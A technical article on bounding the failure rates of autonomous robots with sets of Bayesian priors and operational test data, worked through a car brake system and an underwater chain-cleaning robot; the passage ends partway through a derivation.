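# Bounding the failure rates of autonomous robots with sets of priors and operational test data

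## Failure rates, test records and why the prior matters

The failure rate of a machine is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure. The unit is usually a mile for a driverless car, and it might be an hour of cleaning for an underwater robot that cleans mooring chains. Engineers use the probability of failure per demand for systems that act only on request, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The evidence comes from operational testing, which means running the system in conditions that represent its real use and recording the exposure and the failures.

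The failure rate of a reliable robot is hard to estimate because the robot seldom fails. If it completes 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that result fits a rate of one failure in ten thousand hours about as well as one in ten million. Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine test results with other knowledge, such as verification work or the history of similar products. They express that knowledge as a probability distribution for the unknown rate, called the prior, and update it with the test data. When there are so few failures on record, the answer depends heavily on which prior the assessor chose. Instead of choosing one, the assessor can use the set of all priors consistent with what he or she can justify, and report the range of answers they give, or the worst one.

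Testing a robot in conditions that represent its real use is a demanding requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment. The same operating system performs very differently from one site to another. If a robot is tested on roads or in water that don't represent those where it will operate, no choice of prior can correct the mismatch.

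### Two models of a test record

The Bernoulli model treats each mile, or each demand, as an independent trial with the same probability of failure, p. A particular record with k failures in N trials then has probability p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k). In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the model to driverless cars, with one mile as the trial. They admit that its assumptions may not hold, because manufacturers update the software during testing and road conditions change. They argue that a simple safety subsystem might still hold the overall failure rate roughly steady while the machine-learned driving software changes. They call the model a first approximation, which seems fair.

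The Poisson model suits continuous operation. Failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, and the chance of n failures in t hours is

(λt)^n · e^(−λt) / n!

For a log with no failures this shrinks to e^(−λt).

When failures are rare, the Bernoulli and Poisson models give nearly the same results. Butler and Finelli show this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with a control program that processes K inputs per hour, each with failure probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p this is approximately 1 − e^(−Ktp), the formula for a Poisson process with rate Kp. They also argue, against an old objection, that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program is either right or wrong. Inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so the wrong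 outputs come at random times.

### Bayes' rule for an unknown rate

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test record to give the posterior, the updated distribution for the failure rate λ. It multiplies the prior density at each value of λ by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record if λ had that value, and then rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The mean of the posterior is a common single-number estimate of the rate.

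For the Poisson model the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. The likelihood, as a function of λ, is proportional to λ^n · e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(n+α−1) · e^(−(t+β)λ)

which is again a gamma density, with α + n in place of α and β + t in place of β. Its mean is therefore (n + α)/(t + β). Now write t0 for β and λ0 for the prior mean, so that α = t0·λ0. The posterior mean becomes

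(n + t0·λ0) / (t + t0)

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, write the posterior mean failure rate as a weighted average of the prior mean λ0 and the observed rate n/t, with weights proportional to t0 and t. A prior with strength t0 therefore counts as much as t0 hours of imaginary testing with t0·λ0 failures.

Priors other than the gamma can also be read as imaginary data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents a 1979 result of Diaconis and Ylvisaker showing that, for a wide class of standard models, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the same kind and the prior mean acts as the mean of n0 past observations. In the Bernoulli model, the prior is a beta distribution, and its strength is measured in trials instead of hours. However, averaging can hide a conflict between the prior and the data.

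### One clean record, three answers

The table compares three assessors who have different gamma priors for the failure rate of a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. The last column gives the probability that each assessor assigns, before any test, to a failure rate below one in a million per hour.

| Prior strength t0 (hours) | Prior mean λ0 (per hour) | Imaginary failures t0·λ0 | Posterior mean (per hour) | Prior probability that the rate is below 0.000001 |
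|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | about 90% |

The highest estimate is about ninety times the lowest, on identical evidence. The 10-hour prior is the most worrying because it looks modest, with the same mean as the 1,000-hour prior and the weight of only ten hours of data. Yet it produces by far the lowest estimate, because a gamma distribution with 0.01 imaginary failures puts nearly all its probability close to zero, and only a long thin tail keeps its mean at 0.001. An assessor who thought of it as "hardly any prior information" would have unknowingly assumed a 90% chance that the robot almost never fails.

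Zhao, Salako and colleagues make this complaint about full priors in general. People choose a curve because it seems plausible or makes the integrals easy, and that choice adds "extra, unjustified assumptions" to the result. These assumptions would matter little if there were many failures. If the robot had run for 100,000 hours and failed 50 times, all three priors would give a posterior mean within 2% of 0.0005.

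### Why more testing rarely settles it

The natural reply is to test for longer. For the most demanding requirements, two papers from 1993 argued that this cannot work.

Littlewood and Strigini started from a requirement common in civil aviation, fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating over thirty years has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. They then asked what can be concluded from a test record with no failures. Under a prior that spreads its weight evenly over all rates, a system that has survived t hours has probability t/(t + s) of surviving s hours more. It therefore has only even odds of surviving another t hours, so a billion hours of failure-free testing are needed to give even odds of surviving a billion more.

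An informative prior helps less than one would hope. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found a gamma prior that just reaches this target after a failure-free test. But under that prior, the system already has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. The test adds only about four percentage points, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior.

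Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. A failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. They found that the expected wait drops to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Testing a flight control computer can't be sped up this way because the computer already receives ten or more inputs per second in normal operation.

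A developer's track record can justify the strong prior only up to a point. If a development method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor started with no view of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so there is still a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target.

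Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10^−4 per demand. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having said this and explain that the limits can change because they depend on the system and the evidence. Cheap simulation has changed them, and has also shifted the doubt from the length of the test to the test equipment, including the oracle, which decides whether an output was correct. They think their basic message still holds.

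### Updating a whole set of priors

If the log is not enough to determine the failure rate and no single prior deserves full trust, an assessor can use a set of defensible priors. Generalised Bayesian inference updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and gives the range of results. For the three assessors above, the posterior means range from 0.00001 to 0.0009 per hour. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues let t0 and λ0 each vary over a range, which is useful when experts propose different values.

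Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish two ways to use the output. An assessor can check robustness by looking at the width of the range to see how much the choice of prior matters, or be conservative by taking the least favourable value and asking whether the system is acceptable even then. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the worst posterior mean does not necessarily give the worst chance of surviving the next thousand demands.

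The argument for updating each prior separately, rather than treating the set as a whole, comes from the theory that the statistician Peter Walley set out in 1991. *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, by Miranda, summarizes it. Walley treats beliefs as betting prices, where the price of an uncertain reward is the most a person would pay for it. These prices are coherent if no combination of accepted bets loses money whatever happens, and if no combination implies that the person should have offered more for some reward than the stated price. For any coherent prices, there is a set of probability distributions such that each price is the lowest expected value of the reward across the set. A set that contains every mixture of its members is convex, and a convex set of distributions is called a credal set.

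Now consider a bet on a reward f that only stands if an event B occurs; for present purposes B is the test record. Under any one distribution P in the set, the expected gain from paying a price μ is

P(B) · (E[f | B] − μ)

where E[f | B] is the expected value of f after an ordinary Bayes update. Let μ be the lowest of these updated values across the set. The expected gain is then zero under the least favourable distribution and zero or better under the others, so the bet is just acceptable. At any higher price, at least one distribution predicts a loss. At any lower price, the person turns down bets that his or her existing prices already endorse. Provided the probability of B stays above zero across the whole set, coherence leaves only one possible price, and it is the lowest of the separately updated values. This is Walley's generalised Bayes' rule.

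Miranda illustrates how to update a set of probability distributions with a race between three horses, a, b and c. The lowest probabilities of winning are 0.1 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.3 for c, with 0.4 for "a or b", 0.6 for "a or c" and 0.7 for "b or c". We then learn that c will not run. Updating every distribution that satisfies these bounds gives a lowest probability of 0.2 for a and about 0.45 for b. Updating the bounds directly, by dividing the lowest probability of a (0.1) by the highest probability of "a or b" (0.7), gives 0.14 for a, which is too low because no distribution in the set has both of those values at once.

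Coherence is only a modest virtue. The theory is more delicate when there are infinitely many possible observations, and if the lowest probability of B is zero, the rule no longer determines a single price. Augustin, in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, cautions that with a set of priors, waiting for the record, updating and then deciding can produce a worse plan than choosing a response to every possible record in advance. With a single prior, the two approaches give the same result.

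### Three intervals that look alike

Readers can easily mistake the range of posterior means for something more familiar. The example here is again 1,000 hours without a failure, with the prior of strength 1,000 hours and mean 0.001.

A 95% confidence interval for the rate, which uses no prior, runs from 0 to 0.003 per hour. If the true rate were above 0.003, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. This describes how severe the test was, and does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

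For someone who accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate lies within the 95% credible interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.0015. With the flat prior from Littlewood and Strigini's argument, the upper end would have been 0.003, which equals the confidence bound but has a quite different meaning.

The posterior-mean interval runs from the lowest to the highest posterior mean over the set of priors. If the set holds only this one prior, both ends of the interval are 0.0005, so its width is zero. The width would also have been zero after ten hours of testing, with both ends at about 0.00099, and before any testing. A narrow posterior-mean interval shows that the priors give similar posterior means. This may be because the data outweighed the differences between the priors, or because the set contains very few of them.

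The definition of the interval also does not guarantee that it contains the true rate, although Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues describe their estimator for rare events as robust in the sense that the true rates fall within the estimated intervals. A robot with a true rate of 0.002 failures per hour has about a 13% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, and the three assessors would then report a range with an upper limit of 0.0009.

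### Two meanings of "nonparametric"

Papers in this field often call their methods nonparametric, meaning that the methods do not assume a named family of distributions. The term alone does not specify which distribution this applies to.

*Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) models component lifetimes nonparametrically. It treats the probability that a component still works at each time on a grid as a separate unknown, whereas an engineer would normally assume that lifetimes follow some standard curve and estimate its parameters. The priors for these unknowns are ordinary beta distributions, which are parametric.

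Salako and Muhammad do the reverse. They use a parametric model of failures, the Bernoulli process, but a nonparametric set of priors. The set contains every prior, whatever its shape, that satisfies a few probability statements about the failure probability. A set of gamma priors for a Poisson rate is parametric in both the failure model and the prior.

### How large the set can be

Admitting every possible prior to avoid making assumptions makes it impossible to learn from the data. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, cite Walley's proof that an entirely unrestricted set of priors stays entirely unrestricted after updating, whatever the data and however much of it there is.

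If the set contains every possible prior, test data cannot narrow the range of posterior means. One such prior puts all its probability on a rate of exactly 5 failures per hour. Bayes' rule can only reweight values that have some probability under the prior, so the posterior mean is still 5 after 1,000 hours without a failure. The same is true of a prior that puts all its probability on 0.0001, or on any other rate. Excluding these priors does not help, because the set can still contain priors that are almost as concentrated. For example, a gamma prior with a mean of 1 failure per hour and a strength of a billion hours still has a posterior mean of almost exactly 1 after 1,000 hours without a failure.

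Limiting the prior strength makes learning possible again. In the Bernoulli model, suppose every prior is a beta distribution with the weight of one trial, so that before testing the expected failure probability could be anything between 0 and 1. Walley called this state near-ignorance. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the expected failure probability lies between 0 and 1/1,001. This approach does not carry over directly to a rate per hour, because a rate has no natural maximum. If t0 is fixed and λ0 can grow without limit, the upper end of the posterior-mean interval is still infinite, so an assessor who works in hours has to cap the prior mean as well.

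Piatti and colleagues found a worse problem with near-ignorance, which can stop working as soon as the observations are imperfect. The most pessimistic priors in the beta example are arbitrarily close to certainty that every demand fails, and only a success that could not have been a failure can rule them out. If there is any chance, however small, that the log records a failure as a success, no amount of logged data can rule out those priors, and the upper bound stays at 1. Real test logs have this imperfection. With a single ordinary prior, such a small error rate would hardly change the answer.

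They conclude that statisticians should look for states of belief that are very weak but stronger than near-ignorance. For a failure rate, the assessor therefore has to state and defend a ceiling on t0 and a range for λ0, or a claim such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 0.001.

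## A car brake system: reliability bounds without an assumed lifetime distribution

A new machine has often hardly been tested as a whole, even when engineers have bench-tested its parts many times. Walter and colleagues use bench tests of the parts to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the whole machine still works at a given time. They use a set of priors in which both the prior mean and the prior strength vary within stated ranges. Their main example is a simplified car brake, which is an illustration rather than a robot trial. They name no vehicle, unit of time or source for the component lifetimes. The example shows in detail how a set of priors behaves when test results contradict it.

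### One unknown for each point in time

Walter and colleagues estimate, for each type of component and each time t on a grid, the probability p that a component of that type still works at time t. This avoids assuming a standard lifetime curve, such as the Weibull distribution. If the real lifetimes did not follow the assumed curve, more data would not correct the mistake. When engineers run N components of one type until they fail, the method needs only N and the number s still working at time t to estimate p for that time.

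A beta prior for p has a mean y and a strength n. Here y is a probability of working, so high values are good, and n is a number of imaginary tests. The posterior has strength n + N and mean

(n·y + s) / (n + N)

which is a weighted average of y and the observed fraction s/N.

The assessor gives a range for y, from y_low to y_high, and a range for n, from n_low to n_high. The set contains every beta prior with values in those ranges, and Bayes' rule updates each one. The ends of the posterior-mean interval are then:

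| End of the interval | If the observed fraction is | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | y_low or more | (n_high·y_low + s) / (n_high + N) |
| Lowest | less than y_low | (n_low·y_low + s) / (n_low + N) |
| Highest | y_high or less | (n_high·y_high + s) / (n_high + N) |
| Highest | more than y_high | (n_low·y_high + s) / (n_low + N) |

Each prior moves the estimate from the observed fraction towards y, and a larger n moves it further. If the observed fraction is above y_low, the lowest estimate comes from the prior that lowers it most. If the fraction is below y_low, every prior in the set raises the estimate, so the lowest estimate comes from the prior that raises it least.

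### When the tests contradict the prior

Suppose an assessor expects about 75% of the components to work at time t. Engineers test 16 of them, and either 12 still work at t, as expected, or none does. The table compares a single prior with two sets of priors.

| Prior | 12 of 16 work | None of 16 works |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior, mean 0.75, strength 8 | mean 0.75, standard deviation 0.087 | mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.087 |
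| Set, mean 0.7 to 0.8, strength 8 | means 0.733 to 0.767 | means 0.233 to 0.267 |
| Set, mean 0.7 to 0.8, strength 1 to 8 | means 0.733 to 0.767 | means 0.041 to 0.267 |

With the single prior, the standard deviation falls from 0.144 before the tests to 0.087 after them, whichever result occurs. The assessor is therefore as confident after a result that contradicts the prior as after one that confirms it. The standard deviations after the two results are exactly equal only because 0.25 and 0.75 are equally far from one half, but the problem is general, because the update averages the prior with the data and so hides any disagreement between them.

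A range of prior means does not solve this on its own. If every prior in the set has the same strength n, the posterior-mean interval has width

n·(y_high − y_low) / (n + N)

and the test result s does not appear in the formula. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, showed that a whole class of models with sets of priors has this defect, and proposed an extension that removes it. The remedy is to let the strength vary too. Walley had already done this for success-or-failure data in 1991, as Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) point out in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*.

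In this model, prior-data conflict means that the observed fraction lies outside the range from y_low to y_high. The assessor expected between N·y_low and N·y_high components to work. If s misses that range by d components, the interval has the width given above, with n_high as the strength, plus an extra

d·(n_high − n_low) / ((n_high + N)·(n_low + N))

In the example, the assessor expected between 11.2 and 12.8 working components and saw none, so d is 11.2 and the extra width is 0.192. The whole interval is 0.226 wide. It was 0.1 wide before any tests, so the 16 tests made the estimate less precise, which seems right when the results are so far outside the expected range.

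The extra width always appears at the end of the interval nearer to the data, so bad results lower the bottom end and surprisingly good results raise the top end. Suppose y runs from 0.90 to 0.95, n runs from 1 to 8, and all of 20 tested components work. The observed fraction of 1 is above 0.95, so the data conflict with the prior. The interval runs from 0.971 to 0.998, whereas fixing n at 8 would give 0.971 to 0.986. The lower end is the same in both cases, so a safety assessor who relies on it loses nothing. Whether a wider interval is more cautious therefore depends on which end has moved.

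The effect also depends on the question. Walter and colleagues consider a new machine with five of the components from the 16-component test and ask how likely it is that at most two of them work. Before testing, the probability is between 0.10 and 0.28. It is between 0.11 and 0.14 if 12 of the 16 worked, and between 0.86 and 1.00 if none did. The conflict makes the range for no working components more than four times as wide as the range for 12, but still slightly narrower than the range before testing.

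### Does the interval widen at the right moment?

The 2011 paper by Walter and colleagues criticises the rectangular set, in which y and n vary independently, for reacting too abruptly. The extra width appears as soon as the observed fraction leaves the expected range, however few tests there are. If the assessor expected at most 60% successes, seven successes in ten tests count as a conflict, which they call "somewhat picky".

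The problem is clearest after a single test, when the observed fraction is either 1 or 0 and so lies outside a range such as 0.7 to 0.8. With strengths from 1 to 8, one success changes that range to 0.733 to 0.9. Its width grows from 0.1 to 0.167, even though the result is unsurprising. An assessor who updates after every test should therefore not treat early widening as a warning sign.

They also object that a large n gives the expert's opinion more weight but makes the posterior-mean interval wider. As a result, a confident expert who turns out to be right gets a less precise answer than a less confident one. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) addresses this by replacing the rectangle with a curved region called a boat shape. This region still produces wider intervals when the data conflict with the prior, and it gives extra precision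 when they agree closely. However, it is harder to handle than the four numbers that define a rectangle, which an expert can state directly.

### From components to a whole machine

To calculate a machine's reliability from that of its components, Walter and colleagues use the survival signature, which Coolen and Coolen-Maturi introduced in 2012. It gives the probability that the machine works when exactly l1 components of type 1 work, l2 of type 2, and so on. Components of the same type are interchangeable, so for a given number of working components of each type, every combination is equally likely.

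Their small example is a bridge-shaped system with two parallel lines, each made of two type 1 components. A type 2 component links the midpoints of the lines, and both lines lead into the same type 3 component. Suppose the type 3 component works and exactly two of the four type 1 components work, which gives six possible pairs. If the cross-link has failed, only the two pairs that form a complete line keep the system working, so the signature is 2/6, or 0.33. If the cross-link works, the two diagonal pairs also provide a path, and the signature is 4/6, or 0.67.

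The signature depends only on the layout, so engineers compute it once and reuse it for every time on the grid. It also has only 100 entries, while a full list of the combinations of working and failed parts among the brake's ten components would have 1,024.

The probability that the machine works at time t is a sum over all the possible counts:

sum of Φ(l1, …, lK) · P(l1 of type 1 work) · … · P(lK of type K work)

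where Φ is the signature and K is the number of types. The probabilities for the counts come from the posterior of each type. They are not simple coin-toss probabilities, because components of one type share the same unknown p.

Suppose a machine has two components and works if at least one of them does. The prior for p, the probability that a component works, has mean 0.7 and strength 8, and 12 of 16 tested components worked. The posterior mean is then 0.733. If the two components worked independently with exactly this probability, the machine would work with probability 1 − 0.267², or 0.929. But p is still uncertain, and the posterior is equivalent to 24 tests with 6.4 failures. The first component fails with probability 6.4/24. Its failure is further evidence that p is low, which raises the probability that the second also fails to 7.4/25. Both fail with probability 0.079, so the machine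 works with probability 0.921.

With prior means from 0.7 to 0.8 and prior strengths from 1 to 8, the probability that this machine works is between 0.921 and 0.938 if 12 of the 16 tested components worked, and between 0.078 and 0.454 if none did. Conflict between the priors and the test data therefore widens the bounds for the machine as well as for the component.

### Finding the bounds without a full search

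For a machine with several types of components, the lower bound is the smallest value the sum takes as the prior means and strengths of all the types vary. With four types, a direct search would vary eight numbers at every time on the grid. Walter and colleagues prove results that remove most of this work.

They assume that the machine is coherent, which means that an additional working part never makes it fail. Shifting probability towards higher counts of working components therefore never lowers the machine's reliability. Their first theorem shows that a higher prior mean always produces such a shift, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. The lower bound for the machine therefore uses y_low for every component type, and the upper bound uses y_high.

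The prior's strength is harder to choose, because a stronger prior can make both very high and very low counts less likely. Let m be the number of components of one type in the machine. For the lower bound, the second theorem gives two thresholds. The right choice is n_high if y_low is below s/(N + m − 1), and n_low if y_low is above (s + m − 1)/(N + m − 1). With 12 of 16 working and m = 2, the lower threshold is 0.706, so a y_low of 0.7 is just small enough for n_high to be the right choice. With m = 1 the thresholds coincide, and the rule is the same as for the posterior mean.

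Between the thresholds, a further check compares the probabilities that the strongest and weakest priors give to all m components working and to none working. If the strongest prior gives a higher probability than the weakest to one outcome and a lower probability to the other, the choice is clear. With five components in the machine and 12 of 16 working, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, which falls between them, the strongest prior gives a lower probability to both outcomes, so the computer has to search over n.

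Such cases were rare in the brake example. Each system bound required 1,204 choices, one for each of the four component types at each of 301 times. The theory did not settle 98 of these choices (8.1%) for one bound and 52 (4.3%) for the other.

### The brake example

The master cylinder activates four wheel cylinders, each of which engages one brake pad assembly. The hand brake acts directly on two of the four pad assemblies. The car counts as able to brake if at least one pad assembly engages, which is a lenient definition because few drivers would consider a car with one working brake safe.

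The signature is easy to check when the hand brake has failed and the master cylinder works. If one wheel cylinder and one pad assembly work, the car brakes only if they belong to the same wheel, which has a probability of 0.25. If two of each work, the car brakes unless the working pads are on the two wheels whose cylinders have failed, so the probability that it brakes is 5/6, or 0.83.

Some other published values look wrong. If the master cylinder has failed, nothing activates the wheel cylinders, so the car depends on the hand brake. With one working pad assembly, the signature should then be 0.5, no matter how many wheel cylinders work. The published table has 0.5 for no working wheel cylinders but 0.88 for three, which are the values for a working master cylinder. If the calculation also used these numbers, the system bounds in the example are too high, though the method is unaffected.

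The test data consist of lifetimes for 5 master cylinders, 10 hand brakes, 15 wheel cylinders and 20 pad assemblies, on a time scale from 0 to 10. The prior strength ranges from 1 to 8 for the master cylinder and from 1 to 2 for the other types. For the master cylinder, the range of prior means lies between two Weibull curves. The method does not require lifetimes to follow a Weibull distribution, but a familiar curve can help an expert draw the range.

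For the pad assemblies, the expert states only that the expected probability of working at time 5 is between 0.5 and 0.65. Because this probability can only fall with age, it must be at least 0.5 before time 5 and at most 0.65 afterward. The expert says almost nothing about the hand brake, so its expected probability of working can be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The tests narrowed the system bounds considerably. Both bounds drop steeply between times 2.5 and 3.5, mainly because the bounds for the pad assemblies drop there. The master cylinder's interval stays wide, partly because there were only five tests and partly because its prior is stronger and conflicts with the data.

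Three of the four component types show some prior-data conflict. The conflict lasts for long periods for the master cylinder and the wheel cylinders, but Walter and colleagues see one for the whole brake only over roughly the period in which the pad assemblies have one. They conclude that the expert should re-examine the prior for the pads first, which is useful advice when there are dozens of component priors to check.

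In the bridge example, a conflict between the prior and the test data for one component can matter less for the whole system. The type 3 component has a prior mean between 0.25 and 0.5 just after time 2, with a strength of 1 to 4, and engineers test four of them. If the failures come when expected, two still work at that time and the interval for the mean narrows to 0.375 to 0.5. If all four have failed early, it becomes 0.05 to 0.25. If all four fail late, it becomes 0.625 to 0.9, which is wider than before the tests. In the late case, the conflict for this component lasts beyond time 4, but after time 2.6 the posterior bounds for the whole system lie inside the prior bounds. This is probably because three of the four tested type 1 components have failed by then, and the system needs at least two type 1 components to work, so a durable type 3 component makes little difference.

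If the prior bounds for the system are very wide, a lack of conflict at system level is only weak evidence that the prior and the data agree, because hardly any result can fall outside the bounds. In the brake example, the expert allows for an almost perfect hand brake and almost perfect pads, so the prior upper bound is close to 1 up to time 5, and no test result in that period could have been surprisingly good.

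### Choosing the ranges

Walter and colleagues suggest setting the lowest strength to 1 or 2 and the highest, n_high, to the number of tests in line with expectations that an expert thinks it would take to halve the range. This works because, without conflict, the posterior-mean interval is half as wide as the prior one when n_high equals the number of tests N. For the master cylinder, with n_high = 8 and five tests, an interval without conflict would keep 8/13 (about 62%) of its width. For the pad assemblies, with n_high = 2 and 20 tests, it would keep 9%.

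The gap between n_low and n_high determines how strongly the interval reacts to conflict. The assessor should keep each value constant over time, or change it only very gradually. Otherwise the results can be absurd, such as an upper bound on reliability that rises as components wear. Suppose six of ten tested components work at two successive times, and y_high is 0.8 at both. If n_high rises from 2 at the first time to 8 at the second, the upper end of the interval rises from 0.63 to 0.69.

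Nobody can sensibly give a separate range for each of 301 times. An expert can give ranges for a few central times and fill in the others with the widest ranges consistent with them, as with the pads. A coarser grid would save effort but lose information, because it rounds the failure times. The ranges should also stop just short of 0 and 1, since the formulas can fail at those exact values.

*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) recommends trying out the ranges on invented test results before the real ones arrive. The expert checks what conclusions the set of priors would lead to, given both expected and surprising results, and adjusts the ranges if those conclusions seem unreasonable. The paper also allows an analyst to use a widened interval purely as a warning and then reconsider the model. In a safety argument, though, an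 assessor who rewrites the prior after seeing the tests can't then count the same tests as fresh evidence.

Aslett (2024) maintains the method in *ReliabilityTheory*, a free package for the statistical language R. According to RDocumentation's *nonParBayesSystemInferencePriorSets*, the function's default settings are a strength of exactly 2 and a mean of exactly 0.5, so a user who doesn't change them gets a single prior instead of a set. Walter and colleagues specifically criticise this prior. People often use it to express ignorance, but it amounts to a definite belief that, at every time on the grid, half of the components will on average have survived.

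### Predicting the next component without a prior

Nonparametric predictive inference is an alternative that needs no prior. The lifetimes of N tested components divide the time axis into N + 1 gaps, and the method assumes that the lifetime of the next component is equally likely to fall into any of them. If s components outlived time t, then s of the gaps lie entirely after t and one gap contains it. The next component therefore works at time t with a probability between

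s / (N + 1) and (s + 1) / (N + 1)

If 12 of 16 components work, the probability that the next one works is between 0.706 and 0.765. If none work, it is between 0 and 0.059. The two intervals have the same width because there is no prior for the data to contradict. Coolen and colleagues combined these bounds with the survival signature in 2014. Walley's near-ignorance set of beta priors, with strength 1, gives the same bounds for the next component.

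The method is attractive when the assessor has no knowledge they could justify using, but it can't use such knowledge when it exists. With five tested master cylinders, the upper and lower reliability bounds are always a sixth apart.

The 2011 paper by Walter and colleagues also describes a compromise, which is to compute these bounds and a second pair that treats the expert's opinion as earlier test data, then report the lowest and highest of the four values. If the opinion is worth six successes in eight tests, the interval is 0.706 to 0.765 after 12 successes in 16 tests, the same as without the expert, and 0 to 0.28 after no successes in 16. The expert's opinion can widen the interval but not narrow it. This suits an assessor who wants expert opinion to be able to cast doubt on test results but not to substitute for missing ones.

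### Unfinished tests, shared causes and repairs

The method requires data on whether each tested component works at each time on the grid. Many tests stop before every component has failed, so the lifetimes of the surviving components are right-censored. For example, a motor that still works when a 500-hour test ends has a lifetime above 500 hours, but its exact lifetime is unknown. The 2016 method can't use such data, which is a serious limitation for robots because most parts of a reliable robot are still working when a trial ends.

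Walter and colleagues outline two ways to handle censored components. An analyst could calculate the result twice, assuming first that every censored component fails immediately and then that they all last for the whole period, and use the two results as bounds. This method assumes almost nothing but produces very wide intervals. The analyst could instead assume that censored components fail like the others that were still working when they were censored. This gives narrower intervals but is harder to incorporate.

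Walter and Coolen do handle censored data in the *Robust Bayesian Reliability* paper, but only by assuming Weibull lifetimes with a known shape. They follow a brake system while it runs and predict its remaining life. In their three invented cases, two wheel cylinders and two pad assemblies fail roughly when expected, much earlier, or much later. The bounds for the system are narrowest when the failures come as expected and widest when they come late.

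Independence is the assumption that worries me least in the mathematics and most in a real brake.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for the different component types, which is correct only if their failures are independent. A brake fluid leak could disable the master cylinder and all four wheel cylinders at once, and the product would badly underestimate that risk. The survival signature allows for such dependence, but it requires joint probabilities, which can't be estimated from separate bench tests of each type. Bench tests must also load the components as the real machine would.

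System size also limits the method, because the computation needed for a signature can grow very quickly with the number of components. Walter and colleagues describe systems with thousands of components as a major challenge, though engineers have to compute the signature only once.

Later work has extended the signature. *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (2018) lists extensions for maintenance planning, components with more than two states, and simulation of large systems. It adds one for missions whose phases rely on different types of components, as when a robot travels to a site, works there and returns. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) presents an algorithm for systems in which several components can fail at the same time.

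The brake model also assumes that failed components are not repaired, so each component's probability of working can only fall with time. Many robot faults, however, can recur because the robot recovers from them. For these faults, an assessor needs a failure rate per hour, with a set of gamma priors in place of the beta priors.

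## An underwater robot's recurring cleaning failures: bounds from sets of gamma priors

Chains anchored to the seabed hold a floating wind turbine in place, and marine growth gradually covers them. Zhao and colleagues apply their methods to an underwater robot that inspects these chains without a cable to a surface ship. If growth hides a chain, the robot cleans it with a high-pressure water jet. An attempt can fail because the water moves unexpectedly, visibility is poor and the robot has to work close to the chain. The robot can then try again or move on to the next chain. So far, the robot has carried out these missions only in simulation.

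Zhao and colleagues model a mission as a continuous-time Markov chain, which is a list of states, such as "inspecting" or "cleaning", with a rate for each move from one state to another. Cleaning can end in success, a failed attempt or catastrophic damage, and each outcome has its own rate. The exposure t for failed attempts is therefore the time the robot spends cleaning. If it cleans for 5 hours of a 40-hour mission and fails twice, the number of failures n is 2 and t is 5 hours. Failed attempts happen often enough to estimate their rate from a log, but catastrophic damage should never appear in a log, so its rate has to be estimated by a different method.

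### The estimator and its proof

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator for recurring events IPSP, short for "Bayesian inference using imprecise probability with sets of priors". The assessor gives a range for the prior mean λ0, from λ_low to λ_high, and a range for the prior strength t0, from t_low to t_high. Every gamma prior with values in those ranges belongs to the set, and each one gives the posterior mean (n + t0·λ0) / (t + t0). Their Theorem 2 identifies the lowest and highest of these means:

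| End of the interval | If the observed rate n/t is | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | λ_low or more | (n + t_high·λ_low) / (t + t_high) |
| Lowest | less than λ_low | (n + t_low·λ_low) / (t + t_low) |
| Highest | λ_high or less | (n + t_high·λ_high) / (t + t_high) |
| Highest | more than λ_high | (n + t_low·λ_high) / (t + t_low) |

The proof needs only two derivatives. The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to λ0 is

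t0 / (t + t0)

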